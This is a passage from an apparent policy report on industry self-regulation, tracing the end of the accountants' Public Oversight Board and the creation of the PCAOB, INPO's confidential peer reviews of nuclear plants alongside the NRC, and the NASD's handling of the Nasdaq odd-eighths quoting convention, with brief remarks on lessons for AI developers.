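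Bowsher discussed the matter with Pitt and the leaders of the AICPA and the Section. On 31 January Bowsher (2002) gave Pitt the Board's final refusal. He wrote that the Board could no longer oversee the profession effectively and would mislead the public if it appeared to. The members also feared that staying on until a new body was ready would look like approval of Pitt's plan.

In March Bowsher told the Senate Banking Committee that Pitt's announcement had triggered the vote, but that three earlier obstructions had contributed to it. The white paper the Board released at the hearing lists them: the Section's refusal to pay for the special reviews, the firms' delay of the narrower reviews that replaced them, and the long resistance to the charter. The profession was responsible for all three, and the Board had put up with them. The Board gave up when the SEC, its main ally in 2000, negotiated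 with the firms without it.

The Board later put off its closure to allow an orderly handover, and it ended on 1 May 2002.

### Rival plans for a successor

Pitt and Bowsher each thought that the other's preferred system gave accountants too much influence. Pitt argued that the Board could not be objective while the AICPA funded it, according to CFO. He wanted private regulation that the accounting profession did not run, a description that the magazine said also fit the existing Board. He had not said who would fund the new one. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Pushes Accounting Agenda* (2002) reported that Bowsher believed Pitt's plan would give the industry more influence than before. Bowsher had a good case on auditing standards, because the charter had put the Auditing Standards Board, where partners of the eight largest firms held eight of the 15 seats, under outside oversight, while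 Pitt's plan would have left only the AICPA to oversee it.

The Board's own proposal was an Independent Institute of Accountancy, which Congress would create by statute. Its design answered the Board's frustrations almost point by point:

- Inspection: the institute's employees would review every firm with more than 100 public-company clients each year. They could open any file, including those on audits in litigation, which peer reviewers left out. For smaller firms the institute would choose and pay another firm to do the review.
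- Publication: the institute would issue detailed public reports on these reviews and on any special reviews it decided to carry out.
- Money: fees on public companies would replace the dues that the profession had withheld in May 2000.
- Discipline: hearing examiners could recommend penalties that ranged from fines to expulsion from the profession.
- Control: seven members would run the institute, most of them with no ties to accounting. The heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would choose the chair, who would then join them in choosing the rest.

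The SEC would have overseen the institute but could not have dismissed the members, because only the institute's own board could remove them. After January 2002, the Public Oversight Board had reason to want protection from the SEC as well as from the firms.

### Whether the Board should have stayed

One way to read the dissolution is that resigning was the only real power the Board ever had. The members compared it to an auditor resigning from a client after a fundamental disagreement. They had no authority over the firms' records or money, and Section IX gave them one of the few powers they could use without anyone's cooperation. Their vote also drew a quick response from Pitt. He had not managed to speak to Bowsher before the announcement, but he wrote to him on the day he received the Board's letter and asked him to reconsider.

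In May 2000 the Board publicly criticised the profession, and the SEC's chairman repeated the criticism. Two of the Big Five then broke with the other firms, and the AICPA soon restored the Board's funding without anyone having to resign. The criticism worked because the SEC might act on it. In January 2002 the SEC opposed the Board, so the Board's complaints no longer carried that threat. The Board's influence over the firms had come largely from the SEC, and it lost most of that influence when it lost the SEC's support.

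The resignation's effect on the law is harder to judge. Congress created a statutory body that July, and Bowsher had made an insider's case for one in his testimony to senators. But former SEC officials made much the same case to the same committee, and in June the telephone company WorldCom admitted it had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. That scandal probably did more than the Board's departure to get the law passed.

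The opposite complaint is that the Board quit when the public most needed it. Enron had just collapsed, the profession's own inquiry into the Enron audits had barely started, and no successor existed. The Board answered in its resolution and letters that it would hand over its work in stages, that its staff would continue working, and that keeping an overseer that could not do its job would falsely reassure the public.

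The later history of the stalled independence reviews largely supports the Board. Its former employees began work on 1 April 2002 as the Transition Oversight Staff, still under Sullivan. Later that month they reached an agreement on the reviews with the SEC's staff, the AICPA and the Section. The reviews ran from May to December, which was shorter than the period in which the firms and the Board had failed to start them. Kirk, the vice chairman who had resigned in January, returned to oversee them as an independent reporter.

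The reviews covered Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, but not Andersen, which by then had given up auditing public companies. In the AICPA's *Report on the Independence Quality Control Systems of the Four Reviewed Firms* (2002), the staff judged each firm's controls effective as a whole but identified 16 deficiencies that needed prompt correction. Seven were at Deloitte, which had not formally disciplined anyone for violations committed during the six months under review. PricewaterhouseCoopers did not check centrally whether its audit teams had marked their clients' securities as off limits, and the reviewers found some that nobody had marked. KPMG had audited the investment records of only 30 partners and managers, all with previous violations. The staff thought a firm of its size should audit at least 160 a year.

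These findings were specific and named the firms, so the public learned more about the firms' controls after the Board's departure than the Board had been able to disclose. The reviews were still limited by the 2000 settlement. They did not report violations, the four firms paid for them, and the staff's consultants included seven retired partners of three of those firms, although none was assigned to his own former firm.

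The staff had no new legal power, so the firms' sudden cooperation probably came from Enron and renewed pressure from the SEC, which announced its plan for completing the reviews on the day Bowsher testified. If so, the Board might have been able to finish the reviews itself had it stayed a few months longer. For about a year, until the new statutory body was ready, the public lost a board that could openly challenge the SEC Practice Section. The staff worked under an agreement with the Section, the organisation they were meant to watch.

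### The PCAOB and its dependence on the SEC

Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Audit firms register with the PCAOB under the U.S. Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* chapter. The PCAOB inspects and disciplines the firms, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB. Much of this system, including yearly inspections of firms with more than 100 public-company clients, resembles the institute that Bowsher's Board had proposed.

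The PCAOB's funding also followed the Board's advice. The U.S. Code's *Funding* section requires the PCAOB to set an annual budget, which public companies and mutual funds pay for, so the accounting profession can no longer stop an inspection by refusing to pay for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog Board to Set Audit Rules* reported that the PCAOB expected its first levies to run from $100 to about $2 million a year, depending on a company's market value. The PCAOB also took over writing auditing standards from the AICPA.

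Congress did not follow the Board's advice on independence from the regulator. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, and from the start it could remove members for cause. Its control over appointments mattered immediately. Accounting Today's *Pitt One Year Later* reports that Bowsher, Levitt and two SEC commissioners supported John Biggs of the old Board for chairman. In October 2002 the SEC instead chose William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, by three votes to two. In the uproar that followed, Pitt and Webster resigned within weeks.

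In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Congress had insulated the PCAOB's members too much from the President, and the SEC has since been able to remove them at will. It dismissed PCAOB chairman William Duhnke in 2021. Another PCAOB chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives went further and passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. The PCAOB therefore entered 2026 as a separate body with secure funding and legal power over the audit firms, but the SEC can replace its board at any time. If Gadinis is right that the SEC now answers to the White House, the PCAOB is independent of the firms, but the President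 can influence it through his power to dismiss SEC commissioners and their power to dismiss its board members.

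## Nuclear plant operators inspecting one another

American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, two years after the accountants adopted peer review. The accountants had hoped to avoid a federal law, but the utilities already had a powerful regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor, inspects it and can order it to shut down. INPO has none of these powers, but in April 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described INPO's reviews as far more intrusive than the NRC's.

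### Three Mile Island and a shared reputation

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had recognised the problem in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

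The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that complying with regulations was not enough. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), it urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". INPO's standards are therefore broader and more demanding than the NRC's minimum, although a utility can decide how to meet them. INPO also analyses mishaps at individual plants and warns the other operators. Such a warning might have helped the crew at Three Mile Island.

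The utilities also had a selfish reason to inspect one another. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, including the well-run ones. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which takes its title from this idea, draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe the poor safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes how the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan later damaged the industry in other countries, halting an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and leading Germany to give it up.

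Audit firms had much less reason to discipline one another, because a firm could gain clients when a rival collapsed. Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they also lost little by sharing what they knew. It is far from clear that AI developers share a reputation in this way.

A shared reputation also gives operators a reason to keep inspection results secret, even as it gives them a reason to inspect one another strictly. If the public learned that one plant was dangerous, every operator might suffer, including those who had pressed the plant to improve.

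INPO has no equivalent of the accountants' Public Oversight Board, and the industry pays for all its work. According to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its members elect the board of directors every year, and the board at that time consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. INPO's chief executive reports to this board. By the usual tests of funding and appointments, INPO has almost no independence from its members. Any strictness has to come from the members' interest in one another's safety and from a professional staff willing to report unwelcome findings.

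### A plant evaluation, step by step

INPO monitors plants between visits using indicators it builds from members' data on equipment, power output and events. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that managers can use these indicators to compare the reactors at one station or to compare their own plants with the rest of the industry.

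A team then spends about two weeks at the plant. In 1991 each plant was evaluated roughly every 17 months. INPO selects the team, whereas in accounting the firm under review usually hired its own reviewer. The team combines INPO's permanent staff with experienced peers on loan from other utilities. The peers know current practice and can take good ideas home. They also know that someone from this plant may one day evaluate theirs, whereas INPO's permanent staff have no plant of their own to protect.

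The team watches people work, which may include a control room shift, a repair job or an emergency drill on a simulator, and compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives. Accounting reviewers relied mainly on interviews and files, which a firm could tidy in advance. A plant can also prepare for visitors, but its crew will find it harder to fake competent work for two weeks.

At the end the team presents its findings to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. If a gap is large enough, INPO writes it up as an "area for improvement". The utility replies with corrective actions, and evaluators later check whether they worked.

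INPO also gives the plant a numerical rating, with 1 the best, and keeps it from the public. At a private annual meeting, INPO shows the chief executives of its member utilities how their plants compare. An executive whose plant has done badly cannot dismiss the rating as the work of outsiders who do not understand the business, because the other people in the room run nuclear plants too. They also have a stake in his plant's safety. INPO cannot fine him, so it depends heavily on this peer pressure.

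Insurance adds a financial incentive. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities set up to insure their property and cover part of the cost of replacement power when a reactor is out of service. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Because the utilities insure one another through this company, an accident at one plant costs the others money as well as public support. In 1991, the separate insurers that covered utilities' liability to the public did not receive the reports.

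### Peach Bottom, 1987

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, was a test of whether peer pressure could change the behaviour of a company that resisted it. INPO had criticised operations there for several years. Its criticisms had reached the senior management of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, but the company did not make the changes INPO wanted.

In March 1987 an informant told the NRC that control room operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant, but they had not exposed the problem. The agency investigated and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March.

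The company's first recovery plan focused on the plant's staff. The NRC found that it did not address failures by the company's senior managers, and INPO came to a similar view. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that its corporate culture had to change. INPO's criticism became public, which was very unusual. Within a few months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989.

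INPO identified the problem first, but its years of private criticism did not get the managers responsible removed. Philadelphia Electric could ignore INPO while its reactors were running and earning money. After the shutdown, the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, which it was unlikely to get while the industry's own experts were condemning its management. The NRC could therefore force the company to act, while INPO's criticism made it difficult for the company to blame the whole problem on a few sleepy operators.

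The NRC and INPO eventually agreed about Peach Bottom, so the case does not show what happens when they disagree. If the NRC had been satisfied with the plant, INPO would probably have had to keep writing letters.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Fifteen years later, both bodies missed a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, called it the country's "closest brush with disaster" since Three Mile Island.

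The NRC warned operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988. In 2001, after inspectors at other plants found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to inspect its own nozzles by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and the plant's indicators showed little sign of trouble.

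INPO's teams had also visited during the years when the acid was eating into the lid, but they did not prevent the damage. INPO does not publish its evaluations, so it is hard for an outsider to judge what the teams told the owner. They may have missed the warning signs, or noticed them and failed to make the company act. These two failures would call for different remedies.

An earlier failure at the same plant suggests why a review of management can miss a physical fault. In 1979 NRC inspectors found a weakness in Davis-Besse's cooling water supply system and recommended another pump. The NRC gave the utility time to study alternatives, and in the mid-1980s, before the pump was in place, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system. A special NRC team had examined the plant's management controls in the summer of 1984 without detecting how much of the equipment could fail.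 The NRC then replaced such inspections with in-depth examinations of the hardware of a particular safety system. According to GAO, INPO's evaluations had been similar to the inspections the NRC abandoned, though more comprehensive.

A second inspector adds less protection when both inspectors share the same good opinion of a plant. Few shutdowns and high output could reassure the NRC, INPO and the owner, but neither figure measured the thickness of the steel. In November 2004 INPO published its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Clearer principles could help evaluators recognise a company that puts production before safety, but someone still had to inspect the steel beneath the rust.

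### The bargain over secrecy

INPO lets the NRC see its work on condition that the NRC keeps it confidential. The two bodies set out the terms in memorandums of agreement, which are not legally binding. The terms differ between evaluations of individual plants and INPO's reports on mishaps, which go to the whole industry.

Under rules that the NRC issued in August 1990, its inspectors stationed at a plant must read each INPO evaluation report on the plant, compare it with the NRC's own inspection results, and make sure the utility has told the NRC about any significant safety problem. They may not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as the basis for regulatory action. Before then, the NRC had left much of this to each inspector's judgment. It tightened the rules after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire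 without reviewing certain INPO reports.

The NRC may not have learned much from this reading. Its staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. The staff could not name one case where an evaluation report had led them to pursue a safety concern. The utilities may have been reporting everything important, as the law required. INPO's evaluators may also have written cautiously because they knew the NRC would read their reports.

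The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds copies of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) reports on mishaps, and a legal fight over releasing them lasted ten years. In June 1982, an advocacy group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for a wide range of documents. The NRC replied that August that these included INPO reports (NRC, 1982). In 1984 it refused to release the reports, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and Critical Mass sued.

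The trial court ruled for the NRC twice, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, overturned it both times, first in 1987. The second reversal came in 1991, after the trial court had accepted that disclosure would make the NRC less efficient and effective (Department of Justice, *Significant New Decisions*, 1991). The full appeals court then reheard the case and ruled for the NRC on 21 August 1992, holding that the exemption shields INPO's reports from disclosure (Environmental Law Reporter, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992). The court reasoned that the government may withhold information a company gives it voluntarily if the company would not normally make that information public.

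The ruling gave firms a strong reason to share information voluntarily, because information the government compelled them to hand over still had to pass a stricter test to stay confidential. INPO's plant evaluations have a simpler protection, because the inspectors leave them at the plant and the NRC normally has no copy to release.

INPO told GAO that it kept its evaluations secret mainly to encourage candour. The evaluations concentrate on shortcomings, measured against a standard of excellence, so a published report could make a safe plant look bad. INPO argued that publication would make employees speak less freely and managers more defensive. Utilities might then aim only to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. INPO also feared that publication would turn it into a second regulator.

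The first part of this argument is plausible. A shift supervisor will probably say more about a mistake to an experienced colleague than to someone who will publish it. But the main evidence for the claim comes from INPO, which has its own reasons to avoid scrutiny, and from utilities that would prefer to keep their weaknesses private. Nobody has compared similar evaluations with and without publication. Evaluators can also promise confidentiality to the individuals they interview and still disclose the plant's overall rating.

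Secrecy also prevents the public from evaluating INPO's ratings. Hilary and Lennox could test whether accountants' peer reviews were informative because the grades were public. Outsiders cannot test, for example, whether plants with poor INPO ratings later had more accidents, or whether INPO was gentler with the utilities whose executives sat on its board.

The bargain has also reduced what the NRC publishes. In 1989 and 1990 the NRC issued about 90 public notices a year to warn operators of possible safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff were drafting a notice about relief valves with badly set nozzles, a fault that could disable a safety system. The NRC dropped the draft after INPO sent out its own report.

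Utilities still had to report such events to the NRC, and those reports were public. The public lost only the NRC's judgment that a fault at one plant might threaten others. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the subject. Utilities would have remained nearly as candid with INPO, since the NRC would have been publishing its own analysis.

The NRC once had a way to check INPO without publishing anything. Around 1981, members of its special inspection teams accompanied INPO's evaluators to some plants. Part of the teams' job was to judge how effective INPO was, and their assessment was favorable. The NRC had increased the teams' inspections from three in 1979 to ten in 1981, but it then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The cut also gave the NRC fewer chances to assess INPO. In 1991, GAO found no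 evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

### The performance record

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year, and by the early 2000s about 90%. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island.

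The NRC's figures show that the improvement continued after 2000, when it introduced its present inspection system. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, compares several measures:

- The yearly number of events that could have led to serious damage to the reactor core fell by about 60% over 25 years.
- Emergency shutdowns, or scrams, have run at about half their level in the system's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
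- Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance averaged about 70% fewer a year after 2015 than between 2000 and 2014.

King, the head of the NRC's staff, warns that part of the fall in findings came from the NRC changing how it assessed security problems. The drop in the number of reactors explains little of the improvement, because the results per reactor show essentially the same improvement. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

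INPO's contribution to this is much harder to determine. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the NRC inspects every plant, so researchers can't compare them with similar reactors overseen by only one of the two. Both bodies also raised their demands after the same accident. Utilities had a financial reason to improve as well. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

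Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports the claim that INPO helped, but modelling cannot make up for the missing comparison group. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's own lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits INPO alongside the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent NRC, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. King's list of likely causes includes better maintenance and plant modifications but not INPO, though INPO may have prompted some of that maintenance.

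INPO probably contributed to a real improvement, but nobody has measured by how much. There is no evidence that INPO could have achieved it without the NRC, because American utilities have never operated under INPO alone.

### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to look for improvements to its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. On 1 July 2025 the NRC began telling inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items that each procedure required. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved much larger changes. Together, the staff's plan and cuts to security inspections reduced routine inspection at a typical two-reactor plant by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

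Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes that do not transfer any inspection to INPO. The NRC still assumes at least two resident inspectors at each existing plant. The staff had proposed an engineering inspection every year, but at Nieh's urging the commissioners made it every three years. The staff also wanted to absorb into other work the inspection that tests whether a utility finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it as a separate inspection but reduced it from four inspectors every two years to two inspectors every three years.

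The arguments for the decision show INPO's influence more clearly. Camacho reports that Nieh justified many of the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to stop labelling its findings with possible weaknesses in safety culture, partly because INPO and the utilities' own programmes already monitored those weaknesses. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had in effect already delegated to INPO some of its authority over operator and maintenance training.

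Commissioner Bradley Crowell wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that INPO's work should complement the NRC's independent oversight, not replace it. He cited Davis-Besse as evidence that individual operators can fail even in a mature industry. He also recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had focused so much on licensing new plants that it neglected those already running. He supported most of the staff's proposals but opposed any further cut to the yearly engineering inspection without a thorough review of how the new programme was working.

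Crowell has the better argument about the performance figures. The NRC achieved those results with more inspection than it now plans, so they cannot show that less inspection will be enough. NRC staff acknowledge in their paper that smaller inspections may miss hidden faults and delay the discovery of declining performance. An effectiveness review is due by the end of 2028, but a problem like the one at Davis-Besse can take years to become visible.

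The public will also see less of what inspectors find. Under the new criteria, inspectors will generally record a minor fault in a public report only if it has had some actual effect, such as disabling a piece of safety equipment. The utility must still correct other minor faults, but they will appear only in its internal records. As the NRC publishes less, more of the detailed knowledge about a plant will be held by its owner and INPO.

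The NRC and INPO still cooperate publicly. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States reports on its nuclear safety to other governments. This cooperation is sensible because INPO knows the plants well, but it gives the NRC little reason to criticise INPO openly.

Relying on INPO also assumes that operators will continue to join it. In 2026 dozens of new companies were planning reactors. Of the nine in a federal pilot programme, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though Oklo hoped to join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, told Camacho that it was too early to commit because INPO's model might not suit small reactors. Some of these companies may join once they have plants to run, especially if insurers insist. Until then the established utilities share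 the risk of an accident at a newcomer's reactor but cannot inspect it. The NRC is still designing its oversight of these reactors and may decide that they do not need resident inspectors.

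## Brokers' self-regulation under the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the AI developers have taken as their model, is a private non-profit corporation whose decisions carry legal force. INPO can shame a utility in front of its peers, but FINRA can expel a brokerage firm, which must then stop trading with the public. FINRA holds this power under a federal statute, and the SEC can reverse almost any use of it.

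### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 dealt mainly with stock exchanges, which already had rules for their members. Many dealers traded shares outside any exchange, or "over the counter", usually by telephone. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would police their own members under the SEC's supervision. The industry organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later.

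A dealer could legally stay out of the NASD, but doing so was expensive because the association's rules barred members from giving outsiders the discounts they gave one another. From the mid-1960s, the SEC regulated the remaining outsiders itself. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 by requiring nearly every firm that trades with the public to join.

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic system that displayed dealers' prices. By the mid-1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States, and the NASD both owned and policed it. After a scandal over dealers' prices, the NASD gradually gave up the market. In July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms to form FINRA. FINRA regulates more than 3,300 firms, according to GAO.

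### How FINRA controls its members

A new firm applies to FINRA for membership, and its brokers must register and pass qualifying examinations. FINRA examines the firm at least once every four years, and more often if it considers the firm risky. It has no subpoena power, but its rules require members and their staff to hand over records and answer questions, and it can bar from the industry anyone who refuses. The accountants' inquiry committee had no comparable powers and studied failed audits mostly from public documents.

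Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. In a contested case, a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry hear the evidence, and the losing side can appeal to a council made up mostly of people from outside the industry. Penalties range from a fine to expulsion. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood, a share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay its customers about $12.6 million, FINRA's largest penalty at the time.

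Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Small firms elect three governors, mid-sized firms one and large firms three. The board, not the SEC, appoints the public governors, whereas the SEC appoints every member of the PCAOB.

FINRA gets most of its money from fees on its members' revenue, staff and trades, so it depends on the industry for funding as much as the accountants' Public Oversight Board did. In 2000 the accountants refused to pay for an inquiry they disliked, but brokerage firms cannot do the same, because a firm that stops paying can lose its membership and with it the right to trade.

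### What the SEC can do to FINRA

FINRA must file every proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes the text for comment and usually decides whether to approve it. Some changes, including new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

Anyone FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which examines the case afresh. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it. A broker who loses there can appeal to a federal appeals court.

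The SEC also inspects FINRA's work. If it finds that FINRA has failed without a reasonable excuse to enforce the law or its own rules, the SEC can censure FINRA, restrict its activities or revoke its registration. It can also remove a FINRA officer or director who has wilfully broken the law or abused their position.

The milder of these sanctions matter most in practice. The SEC explained in 1996 that before 1975 it could do little to a failing self-regulatory body except end its registration or write new rules, and that it rarely acted. A regulator that can only close a body down will usually leave it alone, because closing it would leave the whole industry unpoliced. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more sanctions to choose from. Between 1980 and 1992 the SEC brought enforcement cases against stock exchanges in Boston, Philadelphia and Chicago and against a clearing company, which had to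 pay $2 million.

In 1996 the SEC supervised about 8,500 broker-dealers, with more than 62,000 branch offices and 530,600 registered representatives. An industry-funded private body can examine far more of them than the SEC could with its own staff, so there is also a practical reason to share the work.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. A Nasdaq dealer quoted a bid, the price at which it would buy a stock, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask from any dealer, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250 if the spread was a quarter of a dollar and $125 if it was an eighth.

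Popular stocks had dozens of competing dealers, so quotes should have fallen on every eighth of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no quotes ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 for 70 of them, including Apple. If no dealer uses odd eighths, the inside spread cannot fall below a quarter. Trading activity and other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which left open the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

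Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) describes how dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more on 27 May, and average spreads in these stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on 24 May a senior NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads.

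Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd eighth quotes*, disputes the charge of collusion. Godek attributes the scarcity of odd-eighth quotes to preference trading, in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who matches the best price on the screen even if another dealer posted it. A dealer who quotes a better price therefore attracts little extra business. Godek finds that stocks' economic characteristics explain which ones had few odd-eighth quotes, and that the pattern was stable over time.

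Preference trading gave dealers a motive to keep spreads wide, but it does not easily explain why spreads in several large stocks halved overnight. The SEC's investigators also had evidence that outside economists lacked. They subpoenaed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and questioned traders under oath.

In the SEC's August 1996 *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a)* on the NASD and the Nasdaq market, traders described a convention that a dealer whose bid and ask were at least three quarters of a dollar apart should quote only in even eighths. Before May 1994, quotes for more than 80% of the American stocks in Nasdaq's national market followed it. Dealers who broke it received angry phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. One trader said the calls had worked on him when he was young because he "wanted to be accepted".

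The most persuasive evidence against an innocent explanation comes from Instinet, a private trading system for brokers and large investors. Many of the dealers also traded there, and they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq. A better price on Instinet did not oblige them to offer the public a better price, so they could compete with one another there without narrowing the spread that ordinary investors paid.

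Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC did not think this mattered much, because an unwritten custom backed by harassment could raise investors' costs as effectively as a written contract.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD had heard about the convention four years before the economists published. In June 1990, with NASD staff present, members of its Trading Committee discussed the convention, which one of them called an "ethic", and the telephone calls a dealer could expect for breaking it. The committee decided that a trade association should deal with the matter, which left it to the people who profited from the convention.

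In June 1992 a senior NASD executive sent management a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers. He recommended that the NASD protect dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported the telephone calls in 1993, the same executive told his colleagues he believed the story.

After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the study. It also sometimes restricted what its economists could publish. One agreement allowed it to suppress an outside economist's results for $1,000. The reason given in an internal memorandum was that poor results might bring bad publicity.

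The NASD's structure made this response likely. Dealers dominated the Trading Committee, which shaped the market's rules, and were strongly represented on the local committees that decided whether the staff could bring disciplinary cases and then judged those cases. The NASD's managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners, and one executive praised a disciplinary action as good service to "our market maker customers".

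Dealers' influence made the NASD stricter with some firms than with others. Dealers disliked certain small firms that made heavy use of an automatic system for filling small orders at dealers' displayed prices. The NASD listed a special telephone number in its directory for complaints about these firms, and examined some of them in sweeps. When the small firms complained several thousand times that dealers had refused to honour their quotes, an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints on grounds that contradicted the rule requiring dealers to do so. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases over unhonoured quotes against the larger firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. It brought 13 in 1995, once it knew that the SEC was concerned.

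In New York, committees made up largely of people from dealer firms also reviewed applications for membership. From 1993 they delayed applicants who seemed likely to use the automatic system, or admitted them only with restrictions that the NASD's rules did not allow. The SEC did not judge individual applications or cases, and some of the small firms may have deserved scrutiny. But membership was compulsory, so control over admission let established firms keep competitors out of the business.

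The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It had supervised the NASD for more than half a century but opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the academic study, a series of lawsuits and newspaper investigations. Outsiders had noticed the problem because Nasdaq's quotes, unlike INPO's ratings, were public.

### Separating the market from its regulator

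In November 1994 the NASD asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review how it governed itself. The committee's mandate excluded the matters the SEC was investigating, but in its September 1995 report the committee still found that the NASD had blurred the line between regulating brokers and running a market. It recommended a separate subsidiary for each task, with outsiders holding at least half the seats on the boards of the parent and both subsidiaries. In April 1996 the SEC temporarily approved the transfer of authority to the two new companies, NASD Regulation and the Nasdaq Stock Market.

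The SEC then censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the charges. In the settlement the NASD undertook to:

- take away the local committees' power to veto disciplinary cases, and put professional hearing officers in charge of hearings;
- protect its staff's regulatory decisions from members' commercial interests;
- build an electronic record of each order from receipt to execution, so that investigators could reconstruct what dealers had done;
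- discipline dealers who harassed others for offering better prices.

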